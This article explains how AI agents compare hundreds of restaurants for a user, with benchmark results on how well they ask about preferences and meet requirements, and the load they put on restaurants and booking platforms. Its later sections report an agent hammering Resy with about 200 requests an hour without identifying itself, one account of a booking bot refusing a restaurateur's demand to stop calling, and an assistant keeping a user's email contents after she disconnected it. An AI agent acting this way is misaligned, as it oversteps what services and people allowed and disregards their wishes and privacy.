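# AI agents that compare hundreds of options for a user: how they work and how far they can be relied on

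## The case of 300 restaurants and the agents now on sale

AI agents that compare options are programs that research many choices for a person, then recommend or book one. They run on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and companies now offer them for travel, shopping, insurance and restaurant tables. For example, someone who wants a good table for Saturday might try four or five restaurants before settling on one, while an agent could contact about 300 and choose from the replies.

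The case appears to come from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whom Harry Stebbings interviewed on the podcast 20VC in an episode of 4 November 2024. The episode page, 20VC's *Sam Altman* (2024), lists a question about the most exciting use of agents that Altman had not yet seen anyone create, but does not give his answer. Two summaries of the recording mention the restaurants. In Recall's *Sam Altman* (2024), which has timestamps, Altman describes an agent as something that can take on a long task with minimal supervision. He says people often mistake agents for software that does simple jobs, such as booking one restaurant. An agent that called 300 restaurants to find the best option would interest him more, because a human could not do that. *Sam Altman on The Trajectory of Model Capability Improvements* (2024) has the same contrast and adds a second kind of agent, which works like a senior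 colleague on a project lasting several days. Both summaries paraphrase Altman, so the idea can be attributed to him, but not any particular wording.

A person can ring 300 restaurants, but at three minutes a call it takes 15 hours, by which time some of the early answers will be out of date. Software that makes 30 calls at once gets through the same list in half an hour. Restaurant staff still spend a total of 15 hours on those calls, and only one restaurant gets the booking.

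### What makes a program an agent

A language model is a system that learns from a large body of text and then produces text of its own, including instructions to other software. When the model writes an instruction in an agreed format, such as a request to load a restaurant's web page, a surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. Each use of outside software, such as a search, a page load or a phone call, is a tool call. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by making tool calls and acting on the results. If the web page shows no table for six, the agent may phone the restaurant to check, or move on to the next one.

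A single agent checking 300 restaurants one by one would be slow, and the text of several hundred pages and phone calls would soon exceed what a model can handle well at one time. Developers therefore often split the work among sub-agents, which are copies of the agent that each do part of the task. Thirty sub-agents might each check ten restaurants and send their findings to a lead agent, which combines them. This saves a lot of time, but all the sub-agents have to interpret the task in the same way. If some include the service charge in the price of a meal and others leave it out, the lead agent cannot compare the prices.

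A search engine does a narrower job, matching a query against an index of pages it has already collected and returning a ranked list of links. Even if the list is excellent, the user still has to open each page, find the price and allergy policy, check the booking calendar, and remember how the restaurants compare.

A chatbot that answers from memory can name a dozen restaurants in seconds without a tool call, but it relies on what its language model retained from the training text. Some of those restaurants may have since closed or changed their menus, and the training text can't show which tables are free next Saturday. An agent gathers current information, records the same facts about each restaurant and chooses from that record. Users can't reliably tell from a product's name which of these they are getting. ChatGPT started as a chatbot and Google's AI Mode is part of a search engine,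 but both now look up free tables.

### A dinner for six

Suppose a user wants dinner for six on Saturday at 19:30, at no more than £60 a head, in a restaurant that is safe for a guest with a nut allergy and quiet enough to talk. A free table for six at that time, the price limit and safety for the guest with the allergy are hard requirements, so a restaurant that fails any of them is ruled out, whatever its other merits. Quiet is better treated as a preference, something the user wants more of but may trade against other qualities. Most people would accept a slightly louder room if the food were much better.

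Suppose also that there are 300 candidates and that the agent needs ten facts about each, or 3,000 in total. These include whether a table is free, the price of a meal, how the kitchen handles nuts, the noise, the distance and the deposit. Assume that only three of the restaurants meet every hard requirement, which does not take extreme conditions. If one restaurant in five has a free table, 60 remain; if one in four of those is within the price limit, 15 remain; and if one in five of those can cater safely for the allergy, three remain.

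Someone who tried five of the 300 restaurants at random would have about a 5% chance of finding any of the three. A user who knows the area or has a friend with the same allergy will do a good deal better than that. But the more conditions a request contains, the less likely a few tries are to find a match, so an agent that can check the whole list is most useful for requests with many conditions.

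The work has six stages. The agent turns the request into criteria, makes enquiries, and enters the answers in a comparison table, with one row per restaurant and one fact per cell. It filters and ranks the rows to produce a shortlist, the few options the user sees. Then the agent or the user books a restaurant, and one of them checks that it offers what is recorded in the comparison table.

### What companies offer in late 2026

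Of five consumer products that do some of this work, three compare restaurants: AI Mode, ChatGPT and Yelp's assistant.

Google brought restaurant booking in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, to the UK on 10 April 2026. One example in the company's announcement, *Booking restaurants in the UK just got easier with AI in Search* (Clemence, 2026), is a request for a nearby sushi restaurant that has a table for four and serves vegan tempura. AI Mode responds with a shortlist of places and links to services such as OpenTable, TheFork and SevenRooms, where the user completes the reservation.

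ChatGPT also makes the reservation. *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you* (Komando, 2026) reported on 13 August 2026 that OpenAI was rolling the feature out on all plans, including the free one. The user describes the evening, sees open times at several restaurants, and narrows them down with further questions about patios, vegan dishes or walking distance. After the user picks one, ChatGPT collects the contact details and books the table. OpenTable works through ChatGPT worldwide, Resy only in the United States, and Yelp only in the United States and Canada, so a user in Britain has only OpenTable. The feature has no payment step, so it can't book prepaid meals, and the user has to change or cancel a booking on the reservation service itself.

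ChatGPT passes special requests, such as a note about the guest's nut allergy, to the restaurant as part of the booking. The note is useful to the kitchen, but it arrives after the user has chosen, so it cannot replace a hard requirement that removes unsafe restaurants before the choice. The user would have to check first that the restaurant is safe for the guest, by asking ChatGPT for evidence or by calling the restaurant.

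Yelp, the American review site, already had an assistant that helped users hire tradespeople and answered questions about businesses. In April 2026 it extended the assistant to every category on the site. According to MacRumors' *Yelp's AI Assistant Can Now Book Restaurants, Doctors, and More*, users can ask, for example, for birthday dinner spots with vegan options and heated outdoor seating, then reserve in the same conversation. The assistant draws on hundreds of millions of reviews. Reviews may help users judge noise, which booking calendars do not usually record. They are weaker evidence on allergies, since one diner eating without a reaction proves little about how a kitchen handles nuts.

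Muse and Instinct are general assistants, and it is less clear what they can do with a request like this one. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, launched Muse in the United States in September 2026 and in the UK in November. The Paypers, a trade publication on payments, lists uses including online shopping, booking travel, chasing refunds, renewing car insurance and looking for cheaper energy deals. The last involves comparing offers, though not restaurants. Meta's British partners include Marks & Spencer, Currys, Sainsbury's and easyJet, but The Paypers lists no table-booking service. In the week before the British launch, Reuters reported that Meta employees had raised concerns about the app, which in one case delivered a message containing random bank account balances. Most of these problems apparently came from a bug that Meta has since fixed.

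Instinct, a company founded in 2025, began widening access to its assistant in August 2026 by giving each user five invitations to pass on. The service was free, but some invitations soon appeared for sale on eBay. According to the Israeli business newspaper Globes, people reach the assistant by text message, WhatsApp or phone, and it can ring businesses and make bookings for them. It also remembers users' preferences, so someone who has explained their budget and taste in hotels need not do so again for the next holiday. Of the five, Instinct comes closest to the telephone calls in Altman's example, but Globes gives no instance of it ringing many restaurants to compare them. On this evidence, Instinct can probably book a restaurant that the user names, but it has not been shown to compare hundreds. Muse has not yet been shown to book even a named restaurant.

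It is also unknown how many people use any of these products to find a table. Clemence, Komando and MacRumors give no user numbers. Clemence cites a 140% rise this year in Google searches for "when to book a table", but that measures interest in booking and could rise even if nobody used AI Mode. Globes, citing the research firm Apptopia, reports about 2.8 million installations of Muse worldwide in the first 12 days. The count doesn't show how many of those people went on to use the app, or for what.

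Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, said in a podcast interview that transactions through the assistant were approaching a rate of $1 billion a year, about half of it in travel. The figure comes only from Shinn, and it measures what users spend with other businesses, not what Instinct earns. Even if it were exact, we could learn little from it about restaurants, because an ordinary reservation costs nothing and would add almost nothing to the total.

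### Calls by the thousand

The published descriptions of these products do not state how many restaurants each one examines per request, and none describes an agent contacting 300. Individuals with voice software have come closer. In March 2026 Matt Cortland, the founder of an AI startup, paid €7.80 for a pint of Guinness in Dublin and wondered what it cost elsewhere. Ireland's statistics office had stopped tracking the price in 2011. Angelo (2026) reports in *A man used AI to call 3,000 Irish bartenders* that Cortland built a voice agent with a Northern Irish accent, which made more than 3,000 calls to ask. He then used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to turn the answers into a price index. The average price was about €6.01 and the most common was €5.50.

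That is ten times as many calls as in Altman's example, and it shows that an agent can ring businesses on this scale. The task was much easier than the dinner, though. Each call had to settle one question instead of ten, and the price of a pint, unlike the supply of tables on a Saturday, does not change because another customer rang a minute earlier. Even so, some answers needed interpretation. A bartender in Enniskillen said the price was £25, then immediately offered the pint for £5. An agent that took down the first number would have recorded what was presumably a joke.

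In London, Mike Litman's project First Order similarly uses a voice agent to ring restaurants and ask what to order. First Order's *Press Kit* puts the cost at £20 for more than 200 calls, or at most 10p each. At that rate, 300 calls would cost about £30. Some of the calls reached a restaurant's own AI answering system, which gave the recommendation.

Cost is therefore unlikely to stop such an agent. Reaching restaurants by phone may be harder. In *Calling 3,000 London Restaurants with AI*, a talk about three such voice agents, Litman (2026) mentions answer rates of 48%. If that rate held for the dinner, one round of 300 calls would reach about 144 restaurants. If the three suitable restaurants were as likely to answer as the rest, the agent would speak to one or two of them on average.

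## Turning a request into criteria

A user is more likely to write "find us the best place on Saturday" than to list a time, a price limit and an allergy. An agent can't apply that request as it stands. It leaves out the hour and the number of guests, and "best" could mean the best food, the quietest room or the best value. Before contacting restaurants, the agent has to fill these gaps, sort the user's wishes into hard requirements and preferences, and decide which facts to collect. For the dinner for six, the result might look like this:

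| What the user wants | How the agent treats it | What it finds out about each restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner for six, Saturday, 19:30 | Hard requirement | Whether a table for six is free then, and for how long |
| At most £60 a head | Hard requirement | The price of a typical meal with drinks and service |
| Safe food for a guest with a nut allergy | Hard requirement | Which dishes contain nuts, and how the kitchen keeps them apart |
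| Good food | Preference | The menu, and what reviewers write about the cooking |
| Quiet enough to talk | Preference | Music, the layout of the room, complaints about noise |
| A lower price, within the limit | Preference | The price already collected |

Price appears twice because £61 rules a restaurant out, while £40 is merely better than £55.

The list of facts should be complete before the agent starts making enquiries. If the user mentions after 300 calls that one guest uses a wheelchair, the agent has to go back to every restaurant it is still considering. A change of mind about how much quiet matters takes much less work, since the agent already has the information on noise and only needs to recalculate.

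Economists separate requirements from preferences in the same way. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a test of travel-planning agents, defines the task as constrained optimisation. Hard requirements determine which options are feasible. A utility function, a formula for how much the user values an option, then ranks only the feasible ones.

### How the weights decide the winner

The simplest utility function is a weighted score. The agent rates each restaurant on each preference, multiplies the rating by a weight for how much that preference matters, and adds up the results:

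U = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here U is the restaurant's score, each r is a rating out of 10 and each w is a weight. The weights add up to 1. Suppose restaurants A and B both meet every hard requirement:

| | Food | Quiet | Price | Score with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.3 | 7.1 |

With weights of 0.5 for food, 0.3 for quiet and 0.2 for price, A scores 4.5 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 6.9 and B scores 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.4 = 7.3, so B wins. Moving 0.2 of the weight from quiet to food puts A ahead by 7.9 to 7.1. If price stays at 0.2, A wins whenever the weight on food is above about 0.57.

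The user never stated any of these weights and probably couldn't. Few people know whether food accounts for 50% or 60% of a good evening, but that difference is enough to change the recommendation here. A language model can also rank restaurants without calculating a score, but it still has to give some qualities more weight than others, and the user has no numbers to check.

In a weighted score, strength in one quality makes up for weakness in another. That is reasonable for a preference such as quiet, but dangerous for an allergy. Suppose the agent treated nut safety as a fourth preference with a weight of 0.2 and scaled the other weights down to make room. A restaurant with 10 for everything else and 0 for nut safety would score 8.0. Restaurant B, with 10 for nut safety, would score 7.84 and rank below it. The agent therefore has to remove unsafe restaurants before it scores the rest.

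### When a question is worth asking

The agent can ask the user about the weights, but each question takes some of the time the agent is supposed to save. A question is worth asking when the answer could change the choice and a wrong choice would matter enough to justify the interruption. For A and B, it is worth asking whether food or quiet matters more. If B's food also rated 9, no answer could make A the better choice, because B would match or beat A on every quality.

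The scores also give a rough value for asking the question. If the two sets of weights in the table are equally likely, choosing A loses 0.4 points half the time, or 0.2 on average, while choosing B loses 0.8 points half the time, or 0.4 on average. An agent that doesn't ask should pick A, and asking would save the average loss of 0.2. If past dinners make it 95% likely that the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, choosing B loses only 0.04 on average, so the question is hardly worth asking.

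The agent should ask about hard requirements first, because a wrong guess about the date wastes all 300 enquiries. It can ask about weights after it has found A and B. The user can then choose between a better meal and a quieter room in two real restaurants, which is easier than naming percentages. Some people may only discover how much they care about quiet when they see how much worse the food would be. *Beyond expert users* (2026) similarly argues that agents should help users construct their preferences as well as ask about existing ones.

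In tests, agents ask users too few questions. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 130 vague requests, using a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. All the requests came from one fictional user, and the agents could read a record of that user's 3,051 past activities. Another language model played the user and answered the agents' questions. For a request such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", an agent can identify the restaurant from past reservations, but it has to ask the user for the time and the number of guests.

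Claude Opus 5 did best. It carried out 91.6% of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but got only 69.4% of the user's particular choices right and completed 47.7% of the tasks without a mistake. It asked for about 44% of the details that only the user knew, while the other models asked for 11% to 26%. Sometimes an agent noticed that a detail was missing and guessed. Other times it didn't notice, as when it booked a round trip on whatever dates the app had already filled in. The researchers chose answers that differed from the apps' default settings where they could, so lucky guesses were probably rarer than in ordinary use.

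Ning and colleagues then added a step in which the agent looked for gaps in the request and asked about them before starting. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, and the share of missing details it asked for rose from about 26% to 85%. It also asked more needless questions, and the share of its questions that were necessary fell from about 60% to 43%. That seems a good trade for a dinner with five guests, since a needless question takes a few seconds to answer and a table for the wrong number could spoil the evening.

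Real users also hint at preferences instead of stating them outright. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents with simulated travellers who do this. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight might mention a tightly packed schedule. The agents had up to 20 turns to ask questions, search, and choose flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars or restaurants. In the standard set-up, three of the options for each service suited the traveller, ten broke at least one preference, and five were irrelevant or absurd. On average, the models' answers fitted all the preferences 20% of the time. When the models could recommend only one option per service, the best one uncovered only 26% of the preferences through its own questions.

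The simulated traveller was less helpful than most people would be. It rejected questions such as "Do you have any preferences for the car?" as too vague, while a real customer might well have replied with a list. The models were also from 2025 or earlier. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to current products, but the newer models in *iPrefBench* also tend not to ask.

A shortlist can make up for some of the questions an agent fails to ask. When Qian and colleagues let the models recommend several options per service, the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rose from 0.33 to 0.71 out of 1, even though it uncovered fewer preferences. The scoring counted only the best option recommended for each service, so the gain depends on the user recognising that option. If an agent shows both A and B and explains that A has better food and B is quieter, the user can decide which matters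 more, even though the agent never asked.

### What remembered preferences add and risk

An agent with a record of the user's past dinners can ask fewer questions. In *iPrefBench*, Ning and colleagues gave the model Qwen3.8-27B the 50 past events most relevant to the task. It chose correctly in 63% of the cases that the history could settle, up from 35% with no history. Giving it the full record did not improve the result further.

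More history also made the same model ask about a smaller share of the details that the record could not contain, down from 33.6% to 21.2%. For example, if a user has booked a table for two ten times in a row, an agent may book for two again without asking who is coming on Saturday.

The models also made worse choices for the user when a request contradicted an old habit or when the user had recently moved away from it, for example from window seats to aisle seats. They asked more than twice as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable, so they seem more likely to ask when they meet an obvious obstacle than when their assumptions about the user are out of date.

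*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested memory over longer periods, with 56 fictional users and more than 2,000 preferences scattered through conversations, orders and searches. Some preferences changed over time. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing about 50% of tasks on average when it could read the whole history. It completed 45% when it relied on notes it had written and updated itself, and 43% when it relied on a search of stored records.

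Better memory alone would not close the gap. Even when Chen and colleagues gave the models a correct list of the user's preferences, Claude models averaged only about 51% and DeepSeek models 53%. An agent may therefore have a record that the user prefers quiet rooms and still recommend a loud one.

Stored preferences are most useful for facts that rarely change, such as the user's own allergy. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) sets up a test of which preferences are worth asking about now because they will help with later tasks, including restaurant choices. By that standard, an allergy is worth asking about even if tonight's choice doesn't depend on it. The agent needs to confirm facts about a particular evening each time. It could send one message listing its assumptions, such as six guests, £60 a head and one nut allergy, and let the user correct them before it starts calling.

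Memory also reduces users' privacy. Globes reports that one user of the assistant Instinct disconnected it from her Google account, but it continued to summarise her emails because it had kept their contents. Another user had trouble deleting the information it had taken from his inbox until the company added a setting for this.

### Star ratings and other stand-ins

Even when an agent has the user's preferences right, it can't observe food quality directly. It needs a stand-in that it can look up and that tends to go with the quality the user wants. The obvious stand-ins are a star rating for food quality, the advertised menu price for the cost of the evening, and the distance on a map for the length of the journey.

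Each of these can mislead. Diners give stars for service, atmosphere and value as well as cooking, and their tastes may differ from the user's. The average is also noisy when a restaurant has few reviews. A £45 menu may cost more than £60 with wine and service. If the agent based A's 9 for food on its stars, but this group would rate the food 7.5, A's score with the food-heavy weights would fall from 7.9 to 6.85, and B would win.

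Agents seem to rely on such stand-ins even when they have better evidence. In an analysis of failures by two DeepSeek models, Chen and colleagues found that the agents often picked highly rated or popular items instead of ones that fit the user's past behaviour. Such an agent could recommend a crowded restaurant to a user who wants quiet. An agent can reduce the problem by looking for narrower evidence, such as reviews that mention the cooking, and by telling the user what each rating is based on.

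### Meeting every requirement at once

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early test of agents that plan trips, reported both the share of individual constraints that the plans met and the share of plans that met every constraint. Only the second figure matters for the dinner.

*VitaBench* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied this all-or-nothing standard to 400 tasks based on requests to Meituan, a Chinese delivery and booking company. On tasks that combined several services, such as a restaurant and a train, the best model succeeded in 30.0% of attempts and completed only 6% of the tasks in all four attempts. On tasks involving dining and other on-site services, which are closer to the dinner for six, the best model succeeded in 56.8% of attempts and completed 25% of the tasks in all four. These results date from September 2025, and newer models may do better. Inconsistency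 between attempts still matters to a user, who sees only one attempt and doesn't know whether it succeeded.

Agents are also better at meeting a user's requirements than at finding the best option that meets them. *COMPASS* has 281 tasks in which agents plan trips to American national parks, choosing hotels and sometimes flights and trail permits. Qin and colleagues checked every combination by computer, so they knew the best answer to each task. The leading commercial models met all the hard requirements in 70% to 90% of tasks, but their choice ranked near the top of the feasible options in only 20% to 60%. The simulated users had stated what they wanted, such as the lowest price, so unstated weights can't explain the gap. The agents mostly examined too few options. They also did worse when users revealed their requirements gradually, which is another reason to settle the criteria at the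 start.

*ConstraintBench* (2026) found the opposite difficulty. It gave six models 200 planning problems of the kind that companies solve with specialised software, and meeting the constraints was the main obstacle. The best model met them in 65.0% of tasks, and no model both met them and found the optimal answer in more than 30.5%. The average rate of meeting the constraints varied by type of problem, from 85.0% for deciding where to put facilities to 0.8% for assigning crews.

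Crew assignment is hard partly because putting one person on a shift limits where everyone else can go. Restaurants don't interact like this. Restaurant A's price has no effect on whether restaurant B is safe for the guest with the allergy, so the agent can check each one separately and leave the filtering and arithmetic to ordinary code. In *COMPASS*, letting Claude Sonnet 4.6 write and run code raised the share of its plans in the top 10% of feasible options from 57% to 66%. Code can reliably remove every restaurant listed above £60 a head, but the result is right only if £60 was the user's real limit and the agent recorded the right prices.

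## Reaching restaurants by listing, website and phone

Once the agent knows which facts it needs, it can query a booking platform such as OpenTable, operate a restaurant's website as a person would, or ring the restaurant. Each channel supplies some facts well and others badly:

| Channel | Free table for six at 19:30 | Price a head | Nut allergy | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform listing | Yes, if the restaurant puts its tables on the platform | A menu or a price band | Usually dietary labels only | Missing restaurants, out-of-date entries |
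| Restaurant's website | Sometimes, in a booking calendar | A menu, which may be old | Sometimes a written policy | Stale pages, tests that keep out bots |
| Phone call | Yes, if someone answers | Yes, though staff may estimate | Yes, if staff check with the kitchen | Unanswered calls, misheard answers, a machine at the other end |

### Listings from booking platforms

A booking platform keeps each restaurant's reservations on its own computers and can let other companies' software query them. The agent sends a date, a time, a party size and usually an area, and gets back a list of restaurants with open tables, in a fixed format that needs no interpretation. One query can cover many restaurants without taking up their staff's time.

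Google's AI Mode finds available tables this way through partners including DesignMyNight, according to City AM's *Google comes for Opentable with AI that books your dinner*. Meta's assistant Muse has a similar route through OpenTable, which is listed as one of Muse's partners in Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026).

Listings are most reliable when they show a free table, because the platform that shows the table also takes the booking. A restaurant that looks full online for a party of six may still have room, because it may keep some tables back for regulars and callers or accept large parties only by phone.

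OpenTable's own assistant, Concierge, answers questions about menus, dietary options and opening hours at more than 60,000 restaurants, according to City AM's *OpenTable launches AI concierge*. Restaurants can correct out-of-date information, but it stays in the listing until someone does. City AM also warns that the assistant could misread a menu. Even an accurate menu may not be enough for the guest with the nut allergy, because a curry made without nuts can still be cooked in a pan that the kitchen has just used for satay.

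OpenTable also says that 27% of British diners have abandoned a reservation because they struggled to find the information they needed online. The company sells a remedy, so it has an interest in the figure, but the same gaps would also affect an agent, which can't read a price that the restaurant never published. A restaurant that takes bookings only by phone, or writes them in a paper diary, won't appear among the tables that can be booked online.

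### Websites operated through a browser

An agent can also open the restaurant's website. It receives the page as text or as a picture, clicks a button or fills in a field, and checks what changed. To check the dinner, it might open the booking calendar, choose six guests and Saturday, see whether 19:30 is available, then find the menu and look for a note on allergies. That could take a dozen tool calls for one restaurant. At two minutes per website, checking 300 would take ten hours one after another, or 20 minutes with 30 sub-agents working at once.

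A restaurant's website may have the full menu and a written allergy policy, which a listing often lacks. The website may also be out of date, and a price from last year's menu looks just like a current one. If the agent records where and when it found each price, it can ring to confirm prices close to the £60 limit.

Instinct, an assistant that people reach by text message or phone, relies on websites. According to Fingerprint's *How to Detect Instinct's AI Agent*, it runs a real browser on a cloud computer, uses the user's accounts and stored passwords, and can work on a task for hours. If a website sends a security code to the user's phone, Instinct asks the user for the code and types it in. Faisal's *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (2026) reports that Muse uses dedicated connections to partner companies' websites and apps, and uses a company's ordinary website if there is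 no such connection.

Many websites have defences against bots that commit fraud or break into accounts, and these defences catch agents too. Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026) reports that some users had trouble completing purchases through Muse at Walmart, even though Walmart has an agreement with Meta. On a restaurant's website, the agent might get a CAPTCHA instead of the booking calendar. If it then records "no table" instead of "could not check", it rules out a restaurant that may have had room.

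### Phone calls

To call a restaurant, the agent needs a phone number and a list of questions. Software turns what the employee says into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it. After the call, a model extracts the answers from the transcript.

The phone is the best channel for asking about allergies. The agent can ask whether the kitchen shares pans or frying oil between dishes, and the person who answers can check with the chef. Staff can also offer a table that no listing shows, or suggest 19:00 if 19:30 is full. However, a waiter in the middle of service may guess instead of checking.

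At the 48% answer rate that Litman mentions, a first round of 300 calls would reach 144 restaurants and miss 156. Calling those 156 again would reach about 75 more if they were as likely to answer as before, for a total of 219. The real number would probably be lower, because a restaurant that is closed on Mondays won't answer a second Monday call either.

An agent can also mishear an answer. "Fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike on a bad line, and missing the word "can't" in "we can't guarantee that it's nut-free" could be dangerous for someone with a nut allergy. Reading the answer back takes a few seconds and lets the restaurant correct it. This would also have helped when the bartender in Enniskillen first quoted £25 for a pint.

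When an agent phones a restaurant, another machine sometimes answers. In 2022 the owner of Beefeater agreed to put a voice agent in all 173 of the chain's British restaurants and expected it to handle more than 700,000 bookings a year, according to *PolyAI Voice Assistant Starts Taking Phone Orders for Beefeater Restaurants* (2022). American restaurants use similar systems. When a reporter for Wired tried several, many were slow to reply, and changing her mind about a reservation could make one freeze, according to Landymore's *Restaurants Are Hiring AI to Pick Up the Phone When You Call*. Newer systems may cope better. But even a fluent one can answer only from the information the restaurant has given it, and it can't check with the kitchen about the frying oil, so the calling agent may learn nothing that it couldn't have read in a listing.

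An agent can avoid most calls by checking listings first, then websites, and phoning last. In the dinner example, 60 of the 300 restaurants have a free table, and 15 of those are within the price limit. If the agent can check both from listings and menus, it has to phone only those 15 about the allergy. At three minutes a call, that takes 45 minutes of staff time, compared with 15 hours for calling all 300.

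The saving depends on how many restaurants the agent can check online. If only half of them have usable listings and menus, it can narrow those 150 down to seven or eight to call, but it still has to call all of the other 150. Those nearly 160 calls take almost eight hours of staff time.

### The load on restaurants

If every diner's agent queries 300 restaurants and books one, 299 of the 300 enquiries take up a restaurant's time without bringing a booking. A person who phones five restaurants and books one takes up the time of only four others.

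Suppose a city has 300 restaurants that each seat 20 parties on a Saturday, or 6,000 parties in all. If every party's agent rang every restaurant, each restaurant would get 6,000 calls for its 20 bookings. At three minutes a call, answering them would take 300 hours. Most agents would find the lines engaged and learn nothing, so ringing every restaurant can only work while few people do it.

Even if only 1% of the parties used such an agent, each restaurant would get 60 extra calls and spend three hours answering them. The head of Slang, a company that sells phone agents to restaurants, told Wired that popular places in big cities get 800 to 1,000 calls a month, or roughly 30 a day. An extra 60 would triple the daily total. In return, the 60 parties would bring the average restaurant one booking every five Saturdays.

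Booking platforms can handle far more checks than front-desk staff can, because computers answer them. If all 6,000 agents checked all 300 restaurants on these platforms, they would make 1.8 million checks, or about 21 a second over the day.

On 28 November 2026, four days after Meta launched Muse in Britain, the Guardian reported that British restaurateurs were complaining about automated bookings. Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, answers the phone himself from 11:00 each day. According to Faisal's account of the report, Strauss took a call from a very realistic voice that seemed slightly off. When he asked whether it was a bot, it said it was "an AI booking process", and he told it never to call again.

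Accounts differ on what happened next. Faisal and The Insider's *Британские рестораны возвращаются к бронированию по телефону из-за ИИ-агентов* both report that Strauss found the exchange unsatisfying because the bot didn't argue back. Infostart's *Máris kiborították a randalírozó AI-ügynökök az éttermeseket* (2026) reports that the bot refused his demand and argued with him. None of the three identifies the company behind the call, so it may have had nothing to do with Muse. It's also unclear whether the bot, or whoever ran it, recorded his request. If thousands of separate agents ring restaurants, telling one to stop won't stop the others.

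Other people in the trade objected to online bookings by agents. Kimberley Coke, whom celebrities pay to get them tables at sought-after restaurants, called the swarm of bots terrifying and said app bookings leave a restaurant with no idea who is coming. Her business depends on personal contact with restaurants, so she could lose work to agents that do the same job. Jeremy King, who owns three London restaurants including Simpson's in the Strand, said the trend was making him "more analogue" and that diners would find it much easier to get a prime table by phone. Strauss said he would get rid of online booking if he could.

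These complaints don't show how common the problem is, and Business Quarter notes that nobody has published comprehensive figures on the disruption to British restaurants. If more owners follow King and Strauss, agents will have fewer listings to consult and more reason to phone, which will add to the load Strauss dislikes.

### The blocked Resy account

Booking platforms can deactivate the accounts of people who use agents. In September 2026 a venture investor asked Instinct to get him a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib, a New York steakhouse that takes reservations through the booking platform Resy. Instinct made about 200 requests an hour to Resy, and checked every 0.4 seconds when new tables became available, according to ynet's *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם*. Resy deactivated the investor's account, which he discovered only when he tried to book a meal with his parents. Resy later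 restored the account but said it doesn't allow outside bots on its system.

At 200 requests an hour, Instinct would have made 4,800 in a day for one table at one restaurant. According to Fingerprint, Instinct had a reported 100,000 users in September. If each user had started one such search, Resy would have received 20 million requests an hour.

Comparing 300 restaurants puts much less load on a platform. Checking each one once takes 300 requests, which Instinct at its fastest would have made in two minutes. Most of Instinct's load came from repeated checking, not from the number of restaurants. An agent that checks each place once, then checks the shortlist again before booking, gives a platform far less reason to object.

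Inc. Russia reports that Resy lets people use its platform through ChatGPT and Claude but restricts other companies' agents, citing security and excessive load. The same request could therefore succeed through ChatGPT but result in an Instinct user losing their account.

### Why platforms refuse agents, and how agent makers respond

Resy has also had trouble with bots unrelated to personal assistants. Its *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud* argues that bots and unauthorised resellers lead to no-shows and cancellations, which cost restaurants money. The company told Fox Business, in *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend*, that the problem affected less than 2% of the restaurants on its platform but hit them hard.

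To a booking platform, an agent reserving for a diner and a reseller's bot may both look like software grabbing a table the moment it appears. Fingerprint, which sells bot detection, says Instinct makes the two harder to tell apart by not using Web Bot Auth, a method for signing automated visits. Fingerprint's software labels Instinct "bad" because it doesn't declare its identity, though the company says most Instinct users are real customers.

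The law doesn't clearly settle the matter either. New York passed its Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act after a wave of reselling. While the legislature was considering the bill, Resy described it as a ban on listing and reselling tables without authorisation. Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, questions whether the new booking apps are legal. If the law covers only resale, an agent that books for its own user would seem to fall outside it, but Resy could still close the account for breaking its terms.

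Other companies restrict agents too. Infobae reports that Yelp told TechCrunch it admits only agents with paid data licences. Delta Air Lines doesn't let agents book tickets, and the banks JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab confirmed that they keep agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Users reported that agents had stopped working on Cars.com and Amtrak, which suggests that some sites block agents without announcing it.

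Inc. Russia reports that Booking.com requires AI assistants to get permission before using its site, and that eBay forbids agents that can place an order without human confirmation. It also reports that the American retailer Target keeps a list of approved agents, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and can change it at any time.

In 2025 Amazon banned a shopping feature made by Perplexity, an AI search company, and sued, saying it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to stop. A judge ordered Perplexity to halt its agents' purchases on Amazon. An appeals court overturned that order in August 2026, and Amazon then filed an amended complaint. In mid-October the case was still open and had not established whether a shop can lawfully block an agent sent by a customer. Meanwhile, Amazon has told Meta that Muse's continued access breaks Amazon's rules.

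Amazon argues that companies buying on a customer's behalf should identify themselves and accept a website's decision not to deal with them. Perplexity replies that Amazon wants human visitors because they see its advertisements. Perplexity compares its agent to an assistant or employee whom the customer is free to hire, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Los sitios web empiezan a cerrarle la puerta a los agentes* (2026). Meta similarly argues, in the case of Muse, that a business that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer it represents.

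Meta's argument is strongest for a restaurant with empty tables, which loses a dinner for six if it refuses an agent that was about to book. But with 300 enquiries for each booking, most of the agents a restaurant refuses would not have booked there. A place like 4 Charles Prime Rib can fill its tables anyway, so it loses even less by refusing them.

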